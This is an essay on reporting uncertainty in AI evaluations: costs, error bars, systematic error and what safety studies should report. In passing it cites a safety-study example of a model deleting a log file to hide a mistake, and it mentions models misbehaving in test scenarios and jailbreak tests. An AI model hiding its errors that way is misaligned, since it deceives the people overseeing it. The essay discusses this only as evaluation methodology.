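Repeating a large training run can be out of reach. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, puts the cost of training a leading language model at $50 million to $100 million. Five training seeds would then cost $250 million to $500 million. Testing has also become expensive, especially for AI agents that carry out long tasks. The article gives these figures for April 2026:

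| Evaluation | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| One agent on TAU-bench Airline, a customer service test | $0.31 to $180 |
| One agent on GAIA, a test of general assistants | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| One agent on PaperBench, which involves replicating 20 research papers | $9,500 |
| Nine models on nine agent benchmarks, one run each | $40,000 |
| The same nine models and benchmarks, eight runs each | $320,000 |

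If every agent evaluation needed eight runs, many universities, government institutes and journalists could no longer afford to check AI companies' claims, leaving evaluation to the companies that build the models.

But a team can calculate an interval from a single run. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a computer-use benchmark, ran each model once, as the earlier benchmark OSWorld did. The paper suggests that OSWorld used single runs because a run can cost thousands of dollars per model and because scores should vary little between runs when there are more than 300 independent tasks. These are good reasons not to repeat the test, but they don't justify omitting an interval. With 300 tasks and a success rate of 50%, one run gives a 95% interval of about ±6 points, which accounts for both the choice of tasks and random variation in the run.

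Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much extra runs help by giving 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts and five runs per prompt. As in Miller's formula, extra runs average out only the randomness in the replies. Compared with a single run, unlimited runs can reduce the variance of a model's score by at most a factor of 1 + μ_w/σ_b², where μ_w is the average variance between runs of the same problem and σ_b² is the variance in success rates between problems. For the median model this factor was 1.34, which would narrow the interval by 14%, the same as adding 34% more problems. The most that any model's interval could narrow was 23%.

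Extra runs helped so little because the models usually solved a problem either every time or never. Zhou and colleagues tested only one benchmark, at a fairly low temperature, so extra runs could help more in behavioral tests. In Miller's example, unlimited replies to each question would narrow the confidence interval by 42%.

New problems also cost money to write. If each problem costs c_p and each run costs c_g, the most precise design for a given budget uses √(μ_w c_p / (σ_b² c_g)) runs per problem. On this benchmark, Zhou and colleagues found that repeating runs began to give more precision for the same budget once a problem cost about 3.5 times as much as a run. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives a related method for choosing tasks and repeats in advance to get the narrowest interval for a fixed budget.

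Authors sometimes cite cost when it isn't the real obstacle. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026), a study of errors by scientific agents, answers No to the checklist item on error bars, citing "prohibitive computational cost", although the total bill was about $350. On one set of 800 questions, the two best models scored 74.7% and 73.9%. Even with a correlation of 0.7 between their results on individual questions, the margin of error on the 0.8-point gap would be about ±2.3 points. The authors could have calculated the exact margin from data they already had.

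Cost is a better argument against reporting uncertainty when the claim is about a training method. *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models* (Williams, 2026) distinguishes comparing finished models from comparing the methods that produced them. A company that can't afford more training runs should limit its claim to the model it tested. It could also repeat the method on smaller models and warn that the results may not carry over.

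### Results that seem too large to need a test

Some results are convincing without any statistics. Recht gives the example of a mathematics test with 15 questions. It is interesting if a machine can solve even one of them, and readers can look at the answers themselves. Similarly, a safety study needs only one clear transcript to show that a model is capable of something, such as deleting a log file to hide a mistake.

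Very large differences can also be convincing without an uncertainty estimate if the prompts are independent and the scoring is sound. If a model misbehaves in 20 of 20 scenarios with a certain instruction and in 0 of 20 without it, chance is not a serious explanation. But the size of the effect may still be uncertain. A model that misbehaves in five of five scenarios clearly has a problem, but the 95% Wilson interval for its rate of misbehavior runs from 57% to 100%.

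*How Should We Critique Research?* suggests judging a criticism by whether it would change a conclusion or a decision. Suppose a company will not release a model that misbehaves more than 5% of the time. If the model misbehaves in 12 of 20 scenarios, the interval runs from 39% to 78%, and the company would withhold the model anywhere in that range. If it misbehaves in 0 of 60, the interval extends to 6.0%, so the test hasn't shown that the model meets the limit, even though the result may look just as clear.

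A large gap can also come from the scoring method, as in Nguyen and colleagues' jailbreak tests, and a significance test would not reveal this. Authors who consider their result obvious should at least report the counts so that readers can check it.

### Errors that the bar leaves out

In *The Missing Error Bars in AI Research That Nobody Talks About*, Seryakov, a former particle physicist at CERN, argues that researchers also need to estimate systematic error, which comes from an experiment's design and doesn't shrink as the sample grows. Seryakov asked a small language model to play the same poker hand against opponents with different first names, 400 times for each name.

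When Seryakov tested one male and one female name, the model appeared sexist. With ten names, it seemed to react to particular names instead, playing more aggressively against Charlotte and less so against Emma. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 moved the biases to different names and sometimes reversed them.

With 400 replies per name, the 95% margin of error is at most about ±5 points, so each of these conclusions could have had a fairly narrow error bar. Some of the differences between temperatures may be due to chance, since Seryakov made many comparisons. But more replies could not have corrected the first conclusion, because two names can't represent all men and women.

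Other evidence suggests that systematic error is often at least as large as sampling error. For *Non-Standard Errors* (2021), 164 research teams tested the same six hypotheses on the same financial data. The teams' choices caused about as much variation in their answers as the standard errors implied sampling would. If the two kinds of error are equal and independent, the total error is 41% larger than the standard error alone. In Messing's safety and ideology applications, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the corrected ones were roughly two to three times as large.

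Some systematic errors always bias scores in the same direction. Researchers at AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that agent tests with a fixed limit on computation can underestimate what a model can do. Adding tasks to such a test would narrow the interval around the score, but the score would still be too low.

A commenter on Hullman's post concludes that sampling error bars create "a facade of rigor" when most of the uncertainty lies elsewhere. Election polls have a similar problem. *Survey Statistics* cites research showing that their total error from 1998 to 2014 was about twice the reported margin. Readers who know this can double the margin if the pollster reports one.

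An incomplete error bar can still show that a difference is too small to trust. Messing reanalyzed the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work through a command line. The published intervals, which cover only reruns of the same tasks, separated four of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. Fuller intervals separated none. The published intervals were too narrow, but they already showed that 12 of the differences were too small to trust.

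The sensible response is to keep the error bar, label what it covers and investigate the largest remaining source of error. Seryakov recommends varying the instructions and temperature, or limiting the conclusion to the conditions tested. He estimates that such checks make experiments take ten times as long. That is too much to require of every paper. Messing's projections suggest that a moderate effort gets most of the benefit. In them, using three prompt wordings and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A much larger design cost 120 times as much and reduced the error by only another 5%.

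### Standard errors or confidence intervals?

In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo (2026) objects that AI companies commonly draw error bars extending one standard error either way. Such a bar has only about a 68% chance of covering the true value, but many readers treat it as nearly certain to do so. If the bars for two models just touch, readers may assume the difference is real. With large, separate samples and bars of equal length, the p-value for that difference is about 0.16. When two 95% intervals just touch, it is about 0.006.

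Arawjo wants companies to draw 95% intervals and always label them. He would still report standard errors as numbers, which readers can combine to compare models. Bowyer and colleagues have shown that doubling the standard error isn't a reliable way to get the interval for small tests. Printing the counts as well lets readers use a better method.

Even a 95% interval can mislead when drawn as a bar. Arawjo cites experiments in which people treated the ends of the bar as a sharp boundary between possible and impossible values. He suggests using shading that fades beyond the 95% range. This may help readers, but there is little reason to require it.

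Labeling error bars clearly matters more than choosing between standard errors and confidence intervals. Arawjo found that Anthropic described some bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", without making clear which of the two they showed. A checklist that accepts any error bar may produce more bars that readers can't interpret. Hullman, who supports better reporting, is equally frustrated by such bars.

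The label should also give the sample size and say what was counted. Ted Sanders of OpenAI describes a science test with three topics, 150 questions and ten answers per question, all from one trained model. The sample size could be 1,500 answers, 150 questions, three topics or one model. When Zhou and colleagues pooled all the runs in their data, the interval was about half as wide as it should be for new problems and twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set.

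### Why do so many evaluations leave uncertainty out?

Sanders gave his example in a discussion on Gelman's blog in February 2025. Ilan Strauss and Tim O'Reilly had asked why evaluations of language models so rarely include intervals. They suggested that the models might be too large, that developers might consider accuracy scores sufficient, or that computer scientists might not know the usual statistical methods. Gelman didn't claim to know the reason, but he recommended repeating the computation from different starting points to get a rough lower bound on the uncertainty.

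Sanders said that OpenAI does measure error bars internally, and he blamed the missing intervals on "a mix of bad historical convention and laziness" and the difficulty of writing for a worldwide audience. *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (Strauss, 2025) adds that companies have little incentive to develop thorough testing standards, because one company would bear the cost of standards that benefit everyone. Strauss finds the missing intervals especially worrying in tests for rare but extreme risks.

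Training may also play a part. In *the easygoing relationship between computer scientists and null hypothesis significance testing* (2022), Hullman notes that many computer science students take only an introductory statistics course, which often concentrates on significance tests. When they later decide that comparing scores alone isn't enough, they know to use a significance test but not the alternatives.

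*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a blog post for ICLR 2026, points out that researchers often wrongly assume a language model always gives the same output, although sampling, hardware and the test environment all introduce variation. It argues that suitable statistical tools already exist but that researchers have adopted them unevenly.

The cost of running experiments can explain why researchers don't repeat them, but not why they leave out uncertainty intervals that need no repetition. Habit, training and weak incentives are more plausible reasons, though no one seems to have measured how much each contributes. If habit is the main cause, simply requiring these intervals could help a great deal, but authors who don't know which interval to use would need worked examples or software.

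### What a behavioral safety study should have to report

Three requirements survive all of these objections for any study that reports how often a model misbehaves:

- the number of independent prompts or scenarios, the number of attempts, and the number of times the model misbehaved
- a labeled 95% interval for the main rate, calculated in a way that allows for related outputs
- a list of what the interval leaves out, such as the choice of judge, wording, temperature or computing limit

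None of these requires another experiment. Recht's demand for openness is also reasonable here, at least for the score of every attempt. Researchers can publish the scores even when the prompts are too dangerous to share, and others can then recalculate the interval.

Further requirements should depend on the claim:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model is capable of this behavior | a transcript and the number of attempts |
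| The behavior is rarer than a stated limit | an upper bound below that limit |
| Model A is safer than model B | an interval for the difference, preferably with the same prompts for both |
| A training method makes models safer | several trained models, or a claim limited to the one tested |
| The result holds beyond one test setup | results with different wordings, judges and settings |
| An agent behaves safely every time it repeats a task | several runs of each task |

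Conferences shouldn't require a significance test for any of these claims. Williams prefers Bayesian estimates of the size of a difference, and an ordinary confidence interval gives readers more information than a p-value alone. Conferences also shouldn't require repeated training runs from a team that makes claims only about a finished model.
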